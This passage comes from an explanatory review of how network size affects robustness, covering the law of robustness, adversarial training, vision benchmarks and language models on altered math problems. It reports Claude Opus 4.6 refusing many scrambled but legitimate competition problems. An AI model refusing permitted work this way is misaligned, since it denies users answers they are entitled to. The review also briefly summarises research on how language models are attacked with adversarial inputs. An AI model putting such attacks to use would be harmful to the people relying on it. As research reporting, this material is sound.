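Networks with one intermediate layer can't do this if their units respond in straight-line pieces, as the strip detector's do. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved the original conjecture for such networks up to one logarithmic factor. Each unit puts a crease in the function, and creases in different places can't cancel out, so a smooth function can have only slight creases, however large the weights. For deeper networks with bounded weights, Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, derived a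 lower bound that shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, so depth as well as width could make a network smoother.

How much a network can memorise depends on the precision of its parameters as well as their number. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) cites a proof that deep networks can memorise N examples with only about √N parameters. But N random yes-or-no labels contain N bits, so to memorise a million examples, each of the 1,000 parameters would have to hold about 1,000 bits, while most of Kimi K3's parameters hold four. The paper also finds that making the memorised answers robust to very small changes in the input needs no more parameters than memorising them, but that the number needed grows as the changes get larger.

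Nobody knows how well real images satisfy isoperimetry, the condition on the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops this condition and proves a lower bound of about √(n/p) for any data within a bounded region. This bound lacks the factor d, so it doesn't imply that a smooth fit takes many more parameters than an ordinary one.

In *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, Peter (2026) considered data in which extreme values are more common than isoperimetry allows. The original bound still holds for networks that aren't too large relative to the number of examples, but for larger networks it weakens to about n√d/p. Under the weaker bound, a smooth fit might take only about n√d parameters, which is 2,000 instead of 40,000 in the example. Peter also constructed data for which this bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor in very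 large networks.

### From handwritten digits to photographs

Bubeck and Sellke compared their theorem with an experiment by Madry and colleagues (2018), who trained networks of different sizes to resist adversarial changes to images of handwritten digits. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million.

The training set had 60,000 images of 784 pixels, so nd is 47 million. But images of digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which puts nd at 1 to 10 million and overlaps the upper part of the range in the experiment. One parameter per training image would be only 60,000 parameters.

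They applied the same reasoning to ImageNet, which has 14 million images of about 200,000 values each. They guessed that its effective dimension is about a hundredth of the number of values in an image, and concluded that a robust network needs at least 10^10 to 10^11 parameters. The networks researchers had trained for robustness on ImageNet had 10^8 to 10^9 parameters, so they may have been too small to be robust.

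Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, and the ImageNet figure depends heavily on their guess about the effective dimension. One study they cite estimates it at only about 40, which would make nd about 560 million, a size existing networks had already reached. For the digits, they allowed for a dimension up to about 15 times the published estimates. The same allowance for ImageNet gives an nd of about 8 billion, still slightly below their range.

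Even a reliable parameter count wouldn't determine how much computation a robust network needs. If a network used each of 10^11 parameters once, it would take 2 × 10^11 FLOP to classify an image, 200 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. But many image networks reuse the same parameter at different places in a picture, which adds computation without adding parameters. A mixture of experts adds parameters without adding much computation. Kimi K3, for example, uses less than 4% of its parameters for each token, while p in the theorem includes all of them.

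### Size is not enough

A network with nd parameters can fit its data smoothly, but training may not find such a fit. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) studied two simplified networks in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*. In the first, only the last layer learns, and the earlier weights keep their random starting values. This network remained sensitive to small changes in its input at every size. The second approximates a network in which training changes all the weights only slightly. With suitable units, it became about as smooth as the law allows once it had about nd parameters.

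The law also applies only to networks that fit the noise in their training data. If the labels have no noise and the true pattern is smooth and simple, a small network might learn it exactly and be robust. If the labels are noisy, developers can stop training before the network fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which this improved robustness.

For this reason, the law may not apply to language models. Several words could follow most pieces of text, and a model fits below the noise level only if it has memorised which one did. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models have enough capacity to fit their training data almost perfectly. But GPT-3 had fewer than two parameters per word of training text, by Cannell's estimate of how much text it was trained on. A model with enough capacity to memorise its data also does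 not necessarily do so.

A smooth fit also doesn't guarantee good answers on new data. The network of bumps fits all 100 training inputs correctly, but it outputs 0 almost everywhere else. Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between their law and robust performance on new data a "fantastic open problem".

*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) made some progress on this problem. Suppose an attacker can move each input by a distance of up to ρ. If a network has Lipschitz constant L and an average squared error of R on its training data, its training error under attack is at most (√R + Lρ)². On new data, no network's expected error can be lower than the noise level, which is 1 in the example of the network of bumps. That network has R = 0 and L = 2, so with ρ = 0.1 its error under attack is at most 0.04 on the training data but at least 1 on new data. Its smoothness protects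 its memorised answers from attack but doesn't make them useful for predicting new data.

More and colleagues also derive lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant from this gap. Across all smooth functions, the bound grows as n^(1/d), the same rate that Wu and colleagues had found for any function that fits noisy data. For functions with small errors, the bound also depends on ρ. Neither bound includes the number of parameters, so the results don't show that larger networks are more robust on new data.

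Resisting attacks on new data might take far more than nd parameters. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proved that networks may need exponentially many, even when a simple linear function can classify the unaltered inputs. This result concerns the hardest cases. Ordinary images are presumably easier, since people recognise objects reliably with brains of limited size.

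Von Berg and colleagues extend the law to classifiers. The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure for these, because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes the network ten times as steep without changing any answer. They instead measure the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the answer changes. Among classifiers that fit noisy labels, this distance is at most about √(p/(nd)), ignoring constants. For 100 inputs of 400 numbers each, this limit is 0.05 with 100 parameters and 1 with 40,000. The proof covers a finite set of possible classifiers. To extend it to networks with continuously adjustable parameters, they needed a stricter measure based on the scores.

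They also prove that a larger average distance gives a better guarantee that performance on the training data will carry over to new data of the same kind. In their experiments on small images, wider networks had larger distances and higher test accuracy. The average distance is closer to what users care about than a bound on steepness, but it can be large even when some inputs are very easy to attack.

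The guarantee doesn't cover distribution shifts. Von Berg and colleagues cite theoretical work for and against the idea that larger networks are more robust to them. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) proves a link between robustness to adversarial changes and robustness to certain shifts in the average input, but only in a simple mathematical setting. Ordinary shifts can also move inputs farther than an attacker would. Dimming the lamp moved the strip detector's input by 0.71, compared with 0.52 for the adversarial change. A photograph from a new angle may differ from the old one in nearly every pixel, so even a very smooth network could give the two photographs different answers.

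## Do larger vision networks generalise more robustly?

The law of robustness covers only training data, so experiments are needed to tell whether larger networks cope better with new or altered images. Some experiments test adversarial examples and others test distribution shift. Larger networks tend to do better on both, but much of the improvement has causes other than size.

### Training against attacks

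The digit experiment that Bubeck and Sellke compared with their theorem comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They used adversarial training, in which a program searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the changed image. Training therefore looks for the parameters θ that minimise:

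average over images x of [ maximum over allowed changes δ of error(θ, x + δ) ]

Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network and kept doubling its size. Small networks could learn to classify digits with ordinary training, but with adversarial training they gave the same answer for every image. An ordinary classifier needs a boundary that separates images of different digits. A robust classifier must also keep every allowed variation of each image on the correct side, which takes a more complicated boundary and so a larger network.

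They also tested CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten categories, such as cats and trucks. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A wider network helped, but their adversarially trained network still classified only 45.8% of attacked images correctly. It got 87.3% of unaltered images right, compared with 95.2% for a network with ordinary training.

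*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that wider networks resisted some attacks better but gained no real robustness against another, the Carlini-Wagner attack. Mądry and colleagues had tried a version of that attack on their own CIFAR-10 network, which still classified 46.8% of images correctly. An apparent gain from size can therefore depend on the choice of attack. Most later studies use AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks.

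*Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks* (Borji, 2022) tested the effect of size without adversarial training, using 26 small networks with between about 10,000 and a million parameters. Larger networks generally did better under attack, but the gains levelled off, and some larger networks did worse than smaller ones. Part of the gain came from better classification overall. When Borji divided each network's score under attack by its accuracy on unaltered images, the relation with size weakened but didn't disappear.

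### A ceiling near 90%

The most thorough study of size is by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial images resembling CIFAR-10. They then fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

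N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. The fitted values of α and β were nearly equal, so developers with more computation should enlarge the network and the data set at about the same rate.

Bartoldson and colleagues used this formula to choose the sizes and trained a network that classified 73.71% of attacked images correctly, up from the previous record of 71.07%. They also trained a network with 79 million parameters that beat an earlier one with 267 million by about one percentage point. Both took the same computation to train, but the smaller network learned from more images. The formula implies that a network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training computation to do equally well, so longer training can make up for having fewer parameters, to some extent.

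Even the smaller network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to classify an image, roughly 20 times what EfficientNet-B2 uses on a much larger photograph. This estimate is based on adversarial training, which took 7,822 FLOP per parameter for each image, about nine times as much as ordinary training. Running a network takes about a third of the computation of an ordinary training step, or about 290 FLOP per parameter here.

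The formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 FLOP of training, even though the task involves only tiny pictures and ten categories. That is more than 10,000 times the training compute of most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which each used less than 10^26 FLOP. If the optimal size kept growing at the fitted rate, the network would need roughly 20,000 times as many parameters as their best one. But the largest training runs used to fit the formula took only about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of four billion. It also assumes current training methods, and a better method could need far less compute.

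The figure for human performance comes from three members of the research team, who classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. On average they got about 64% right. If they had also got all the other test images right, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The attack had changed some images so much that the original label no longer fitted, and some of these clearly showed a different animal. When the team removed 727 such images, the network's accuracy rose to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

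The human estimate is rough, and the comparison favours people in one respect, because the attacker designed the changes to the pictures to fool the network, not people. A fair comparison would require an attacker who could search for a person's weaknesses in the same way, which nobody can do.

### Attacks remain effective in 2026

Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks that resist attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 network classified 75.28% of images correctly under attack. That is 1.6 points more than Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, which has the same basic design, so the gain didn't require a larger network. However, the ranking's entries stop in 2024, so it may miss later improvements.

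On ImageNet, where the attacker could change each colour value by at most 4 out of 255, the 30 ranked networks averaged 46.7% accuracy under attack and 73.1% on unaltered photographs. The second figure is about 8.5 points lower than the same designs achieve with ordinary training, a loss that developers who don't expect attacks have little reason to accept.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied which images networks classify as, for example, a cat or a horse. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network assigned it to the chosen category with at least 90% confidence. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and by one measure the images an ordinary network assigns to a category vary along about 3,060 independent dimensions. The figure was about 250 for the most robust networks and about 10 for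 real photographs of one category. Most of the generated images still looked like noise to people, although a few from the most robust networks resembled dogs, horses or deer. Across 18 networks, greater robustness was correlated with fewer dimensions, though this doesn't show that one causes the other. The results suggest that even the most robust networks' categories are still far broader than people's.

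### Does a network do better than its test score predicts?

One test of distribution shift is ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that researchers collected in nearly the same way as ImageNet. People are about equally accurate on both sets, but networks are less accurate on the new one.

A larger network may do better on such a test simply because it is better at classifying images in general. Suppose network A's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the new one, while B's falls from 90% to 76%. B is more accurate on both, but it loses 14 points and A loses only 5. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two effects with a measure called effective robustness:

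effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − accuracy predicted from the standard test

The prediction comes from a line fitted to ordinary networks. If networks that score 90% on the standard test usually score 78% on the new one, B's effective robustness is −2 points, even though its accuracy is higher than A's.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks, 78 of them with only ordinary training on ImageNet. These 78 ranged from AlexNet (2012) to much newer designs. Their scores on the standard ImageNet test predicted almost all the variation in their ImageNetV2 scores and about 95% of the variation in their scores on ObjectNet, the photographs of objects in odd positions and places. Newer designs did better on both, but hardly any better than their standard scores predicted.

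This is evidence against a simple version of the skeptics' claim. A small network should do about as well on new photographs as a large one with the same standard score and similar training. Larger networks do better mostly because their standard scores are higher. Small networks are still less robust than people, though, since all the ordinary networks lost accuracy on photographs that people find no harder.

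Resistance to attacks was also a poor predictor of performance on new photographs. Among the networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had almost no correlation with robustness to attacks (−0.05) and a weak one with robustness to blur, noise and similar distortions (0.24). The large size needed to resist attacks therefore doesn't show that networks must be equally large to cope with ordinary changes.

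### Data, training and size

The main exceptions to the line were networks trained on larger and more varied collections of pictures, but even these gained little. One of the best reduced its loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5, and another, trained on 300 million images, had no advantage. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet. Having fewer images of the same kind lowered the networks' accuracy but did not change their effective robustness.

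The variety of the training images appears to matter more. CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web, was much more robust than earlier networks to changes such as drawings in place of photographs. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested several explanations and found that the main cause was where the training images came from, rather than their number, the captions or the training objective. This makes CLIP's success harder to interpret, because drawings aren't an unfamiliar kind of input for a network that has trained on many of them.

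Experiments published in 2025 support the view that size alone does little. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compared ResNet18 with the larger ResNet50, both with and without earlier training on ImageNet:

| Test | Earlier training? | ResNet18 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled data sets | No | 62.4% | 60.1% |
| Controlled data sets | Yes | 81.5% | 82.6% |
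| Real-world data sets | No | 53.9% | 52.6% |
| Real-world data sets | Yes | 61.6% | 67.8% |

The larger network did slightly worse without earlier training but better with it, by as much as six points on the real-world data. Extra parameters may therefore help only when a network has enough varied data to make use of them.

The training objective can also affect robustness. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compared ordinary classifiers, which learn to tell categories apart, with generative ones, which learn what images of each category look like. The generative classifiers were more robust, and differences in size could not explain this. Making ordinary classifiers larger didn't help them recognise water birds without water in the background, or classify tissue images from unfamiliar hospitals. On satellite images, it helped only up to a medium-sized network.

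A much broader comparison points the other way. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 networks on changes such as altered colours, overlaid shapes, blur and artistic styles. They call these changes attacks, but didn't use the networks' weights to design them, so the results mostly concern distribution shift. For each network, they measured the percentage of correctly classified images that it got wrong after the change:

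failure rate = 137.67 − 12.53 × log10(parameters) − 0.46 × log10(training images)

With 100 million parameters and 10 million training images, the formula gives a failure rate of 34%. Using ten times as many parameters reduces it to 22%, while using 100 times as many images reduces it only to 33%.

This is the strongest evidence here for an effect of size, but the networks also differed in design, image resolution and training. Unlike effective robustness, the formula doesn't subtract the improvement that higher ordinary accuracy would predict. Its small effect for the number of training images doesn't conflict with the evidence that their variety matters. The most robust network, DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million carefully selected images and slightly outperformed networks trained on about 155 times as many.

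### Networks that match people on new distortions

Networks are now trained on billions of web images, including blurred and noisy ones. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six distortions that are rare online. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers most of the picture with small patches from unrelated photographs. The study tested 58 networks and 19 people. The people had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture before choosing one of 16 categories.

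The average person got 47.0% right and the best person 55.2%. The best network, EVA-G, got 67.5%. The general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both several generations old by late 2026, got 54.1% and 50.2%. An ordinary ResNet-50 got 19.9%. In 2018, people had generally done better than networks on altered images.

Size explains some of this improvement, but comparisons within families of networks are uneven:

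| Family | Smaller network, ImageNet | Smaller network, LAION-C | Larger network, ImageNet | Larger network, LAION-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT v2 | 85.6% | 42.2% | 87.4% | 47.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 87.6% | 42.3% | 88.6% | 54.8% |
| EVA | 90.1% | 66.8% | 89.8% | 67.5% |

The larger ConvNeXt scored 12.5 points higher than the smaller one on the distorted images but only one point higher on ordinary photographs. Size may help more here than the standard score predicts, though the two networks' training also differed. The larger EVA network gained almost nothing. Two vision transformers of the same size class, with nearly equal ImageNet scores, were 10.7 points apart on LAION-C, but they differed in training and in how finely they divided the picture.

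Li and colleagues also gave one large network extra training on the new distortions. Its average accuracy on the distorted images rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on unaltered images barely changed. The network was already large enough to do the task, so its lower earlier score was due to what it had learned.

Networks can beat people on average without seeing as people do. The best person still did slightly better than every listed network on the mosaics and on pictures with shifted strips and colours. The networks beat people by the most on pictures with uneven lighting and on pictures whose objects were mostly covered, where the networks may have used clues in the background. People and networks also tended to make different mistakes.

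People did better than networks in Zimmerli and colleagues' study. Six participants with unlimited time recognised more than 93% of pictures partly covered by geometric shapes. Under the heaviest covering, even the best of five networks missed about 13% of the images that people recognised. But none of the five had more than about 150 million parameters, and this comparison left out the study's most robust networks. Extra training on covered images brought a ResNet-50 close to people without making it larger, although the improvement didn't carry over to shapes in unfamiliar colours.

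### What compression removes

Making a trained network smaller can damage it in ways that barely change its overall accuracy. If a disease appears in one image in a hundred, a network that starts missing half the cases loses only half a percentage point of accuracy.

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), by Hooker and colleagues, studied pruned image classifiers. According to *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), these networks kept their overall accuracy, but most of the losses were in a small set of categories and unusual examples. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical images, where pruning generally reduced accuracy earlier and more severely for rare diseases than for common ones. It suggests that networks learn many overlapping features for common diseases, and can lose some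 of these features without much harm, but learn fewer for rare diseases.

The damage from pruning depends on how much is pruned and by what method. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that two methods harmed largely the same categories when they removed 90% of a vision transformer's weights. At 70%, pruning changed the accuracy of individual categories about as much as extra training without pruning did. *Input-Layer Starvation* studied small networks that detect intrusions into computer systems and traced most of the damage to pruning the first layer as heavily as the others, which developers can avoid.

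Developers can also store each parameter in fewer bits, which leaves the number of parameters unchanged. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports that reducing weights to four bits hardly affected accuracy on the standard ImageNet test but made one network less robust, lowering its accuracy on sketches by more than four points.

These results show that a compressed network can be less robust than its test score suggests. They are weaker evidence about networks that are small from the start, because pruning removes parts that a large network had learned to depend on, while a small network learns to work without them. Bartoldson and colleagues' 79-million-parameter network, which had the right amount of training for its size, resisted attacks better than a network more than three times as large.

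## Do smaller language models generalise less robustly?

Vision networks with similar training and the same score on a standard test do about equally well on new photographs, whatever their size. Language models are harder to compare this way, because their training data covers so much of the web that many were trained on the test questions. Researchers have mostly used school mathematics to separate memorisation from ability, because new problems of known difficulty are easy to write and the answers are easy to check.

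### New problems for an old test

GSM8K is a public set of word problems that take a few steps of basic arithmetic. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, with matching numbers of steps and sizes of answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A model that can really solve the old problems should therefore do equally well on the new ones.

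Some models lost up to 8 percentage points, while the leading models of the time lost almost nothing. The fairest test of size is to compare models whose old scores were nearly equal:

| Smaller model | Old test | New test | Larger model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 56.6% | 50.4% | Llama 2 (70 billion) | 55.2% | 54.4% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral (7 billion) | 82.6% | 75.4% | Llama 3 (70 billion) | 81.7% | 80.6% |
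| Mistral Instruct v0.2 (7 billion) | 42.8% | 41.9% | CodeLlama Instruct (34 billion) | 42.6% | 38.1% |

In the first two pairs, the smaller model lost six or seven points and the larger one lost about one. In the third pair, the larger model lost more. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a different prompt, the smaller model lost more in all three pairs, so the exception may have been due to the wording of the prompt. The prompt also changed the size of the losses. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 lost 5.4 points with one prompt and 1.3 with the other.

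Even so, Phi-2 solved half of the problems it could not have seen, nearly as many as a model with 26 times its parameters, so its old score, though inflated, mostly reflected real ability.

Memorisation explains part of the losses. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to lose more on the new ones, with a correlation of 0.36. But small models don't necessarily memorise more. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gave Qwen3 models only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, an older public test. The 0.6-billion-parameter model still answered 14% correctly, and the 30-billion-parameter model 51%. On the newer AIME 2025 competition, both got none right. Some cut-off problems may be guessable, but the larger models have probably memorised more of the old test. If larger models nevertheless lose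 less on new problems, it is probably because, as Zhang and colleagues think, a model that can solve a problem doesn't need to have seen it before.

### New numbers in old problems

Another way to keep models from relying on memorised answers is to change a problem's details but keep its reasoning. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with 50 sets of new names and numbers. They also made versions with two more conditions that affect the answer, such as a discount on large bills, and versions with an irrelevant remark. In one problem with an irrelevant remark, Oliver picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then twice 44, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis.

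| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini (3.8 billion) | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Phi-3 medium (14 billion) | 89% | 82.5% | 53.1% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |

GPT-4o mini cost far less to use than GPT-4o, so it was presumably much smaller. The two scored equally well on the original problems but 16 points apart when the problems had two more conditions. This gap may not reflect a difference in robustness, because a test on which both models score 95% is too easy to tell them apart, and any harder test might do so. The results with the irrelevant remark are better evidence about robustness, because the remark adds nothing to the calculation, yet it greatly lowered every model's score.

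The losses from new names and numbers are much less certain. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained the change in about half of those eight. A model that makes more mistakes with larger numbers may be bad at arithmetic without being bad at reasoning. All eight have at most 9 billion parameters, which fits the idea that small models are more fragile, but the support is weak because only two of the 20 models were larger than that.

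Newer versions of this test give mixed results. *VAR-MATH* (2025) changed the numbers in competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 10.8% to 7.9%, and it solved every version of a problem only 3.2% of the time, while a 32-billion-parameter model lost less than 5% on AIME 2025. But the Qwen2.5 models are poor evidence about size, because *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that they too could answer many MATH-500 problems from the opening words. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) varied problems in nine languages. The larger of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models was more robust, but Google's larger Gemma models lost more than its smaller ones. The paper concludes that robustness depends on other factors, perhaps including how developers train the model.

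### Two problems in a row

A model that can solve two problems separately should usually be able to solve them one after the other. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) joined 1,200 pairs of GSM8K problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. In the paper's example, the answer to a problem about unicorns, 6, becomes the volume of Peter's locker in the second problem. Peter's locker is a quarter the size of Zack's, which is half the size of Timothy's, so Timothy's is 48.

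Even a perfectly consistent model would score lower on pairs, because it has two chances to go wrong. If it solves 90% of each kind of problem alone, it should solve about 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the pairs. Hosseini and colleagues measured how far each model fell short of this:

gap = accuracy on pairs − (accuracy on first problems × accuracy on second problems)

"Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal" tested models on pairs of GSM8K problems in which the second problem requires the answer to the first. It compared a cheaper and a more expensive model from each of four families. The cheaper models did about as well or slightly worse on single GSM8K problems, but their accuracy on the pairs fell short of what their single-problem scores predicted by 2 to 12 times as much. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved over 80% of a set of difficult high-school competition problems but less than 60% of the pairs,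 which take only basic arithmetic. The 72-billion-parameter version did much better on the pairs, although the two had nearly the same GSM8K score.

This result is the clearest evidence that a small model can match a large one on a test and still generalise less well. Most models did about as well when Hosseini and colleagues changed a number in a single problem, so memorised answers don't explain the result. The models that did badly on pairs of problems overlooked details when the prompt contained a second problem, and often made mistakes on the second problem after solving the first.

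Training can produce the same pattern without any change in model size. Hosseini and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model extra training on GSM8K solutions. Its scores on single problems and on pairs both rose for the first 100 steps, then the score on pairs began to fall while the score on single problems kept rising. Developers often train small models especially heavily on material that resembles popular tests, which may partly explain their larger gaps.

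Language models sometimes fail a two-step question even when they get both steps right separately, and longer reasoning makes this less common but doesn't eliminate it. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured how often it happens. Llama 3 models did no better with 405 billion parameters than with 70 billion. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones. The failure rate was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. It was 41% for DeepSeek's ordinary model and 31% for its reasoning model.

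*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters on harder problems. Each model had some problems, 33 to 48% of those tested, where it could solve every intermediate step separately but failed the whole problem in every attempt, even when given a list of the steps and their answers. Removing likely grading errors lowers the range to 24 to 37%. The results show that large models have this weakness too, but the percentages don't apply to mathematics in general because the problems came from a set that an 8-billion-parameter model had already failed in this way.

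### Scrambled competition problems

Most of the models in the 2024 studies are now obsolete, and current ones solve nearly all of GSM8K. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, therefore used AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, and changed only how the problems looked on the page. They reversed words, wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid, or mixed the letters of two problems. The prompt always included instructions for undoing the change, which a person could follow with pen and paper.

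When the problems were altered, GPT-5.4's scores fell by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Open models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters did well on the unaltered problems, but their scores fell by 53% and 47% respectively. Claude Opus 4.6's scores fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer, which has nothing to do with its size.

The leading models did much better than the small open ones, but their developers may also have trained them on more unusual text. Among the open models, even one with 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained on its larger model's answers, scored zero when the problem's letters alternated with those of another problem. When Golikov and colleagues asked models to solve several unrelated problems at once, accuracy on the last problem fell for every open model, from 7 billion parameters to 120 billion.

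Whether smaller models are less robust also depends on the kind of disturbance. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted faults into a chain of reasoning and had models continue from there. When the fault was an arithmetic error, the smallest models scored about 0.4 on a robustness scale and models with more than 500 billion parameters scored 0.8 to 0.9. Models of every size did well when the fault was unnecessary steps. The sizes of some of the largest models are guesses, but an error of a factor of two would hardly affect the trend.

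*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found only a weak correlation between size and robustness to prompt changes among ten small models, with 1 billion to 7.6 billion parameters. It rephrased and reordered the prompts and measured the difference between each model's best and worst accuracy. Model family mattered more than size. Two Qwen models varied by 3 and 10 points on one test, while two Gemma models varied by 18 and 37 points on another.

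### When larger models do worse

In a 2024 Nature paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They classed answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, which included refusing or changing the subject. Larger models with more training to follow instructions gave more correct answers, but they also avoided fewer questions, often giving wrong answers instead. People checking the answers often missed the errors. The models still made mistakes on easy questions, so there was no level of difficulty at which users could safely rely on them.

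This is a serious problem for anyone relying on the answers, but it is separate from robustness to changed inputs. Zhou and colleagues found that larger models answered more consistently when the same question was reworded, though some inconsistency remained. The models differed in their training to follow instructions as well as in size, and that training may be why they gave fewer "I don't know" answers.

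Larger models have also done worse on some tasks. A public competition, the Inverse Scaling Prize, collected 11 of them. In one, the model has to end a famous quotation with a different word from the usual one. Larger models were more likely to write the familiar ending, because they had learned the quotation better and followed it instead of the instruction. When Google researchers tested a still larger model, with 540 billion parameters, performance recovered on six of the 11 tasks and kept getting worse on only four. A trend across small models may therefore reverse at larger sizes.

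*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found a similar dip. It gave models evidence on a question and then had the user push for a different answer. Several medium-sized models gave way to claims of authority more than smaller ones did, while some of the largest resisted better than the medium-sized ones.

Size alone also does little to protect a model from people who write inputs to make it misbehave. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Nikolaus Howe and colleagues found that larger models without special safety training were not consistently harder to attack. With adversarial training, which uses examples of attacks, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to become robust. Attackers also succeeded more often when they used more computation.

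### Small models that learn from large ones

Many of the best small models come from distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher". There is little sign that students always match their teachers on tests but fail elsewhere, as they could if they copied only the teachers' answers to familiar questions. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that using distillation while models were first learning to predict text improved their predictions by up to 8.9% on unfamiliar kinds of text, compared with 4.3% on text like the training data. One small teacher made the student slightly worse on familiar text but better on unfamiliar text.

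Distilled reasoning also transfers partly to harder problems. In *Stratos* (2025), students trained on a large model's solutions to GSM8K problems improved their scores on AIME problems outside the training data. But students with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters missed the developers' accuracy target, and a 3-billion-parameter student was chosen to meet it.

*SOD* (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student model by having a teacher model correct the student's own attempts. Under the standard method, the student did worse with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one, because its attempts were so unlike anything the larger teacher would write that the teacher's corrections became unreliable. Giving less weight to corrections at steps where the two differed this much solved the problem, so the training method was at least partly responsible, not just the student's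 size.

The most common method is simpler. Developers collect a teacher's worked solutions and train the student to reproduce them. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) argues that this passes on less of the teacher's ability to generalise, because the student is trained on only a sample of what the teacher might have written. That could explain why a distilled DeepSeek model's results varied unusually widely with the wording of the prompt in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, but one model is not enough to tell.

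### Rounding and removing parameters

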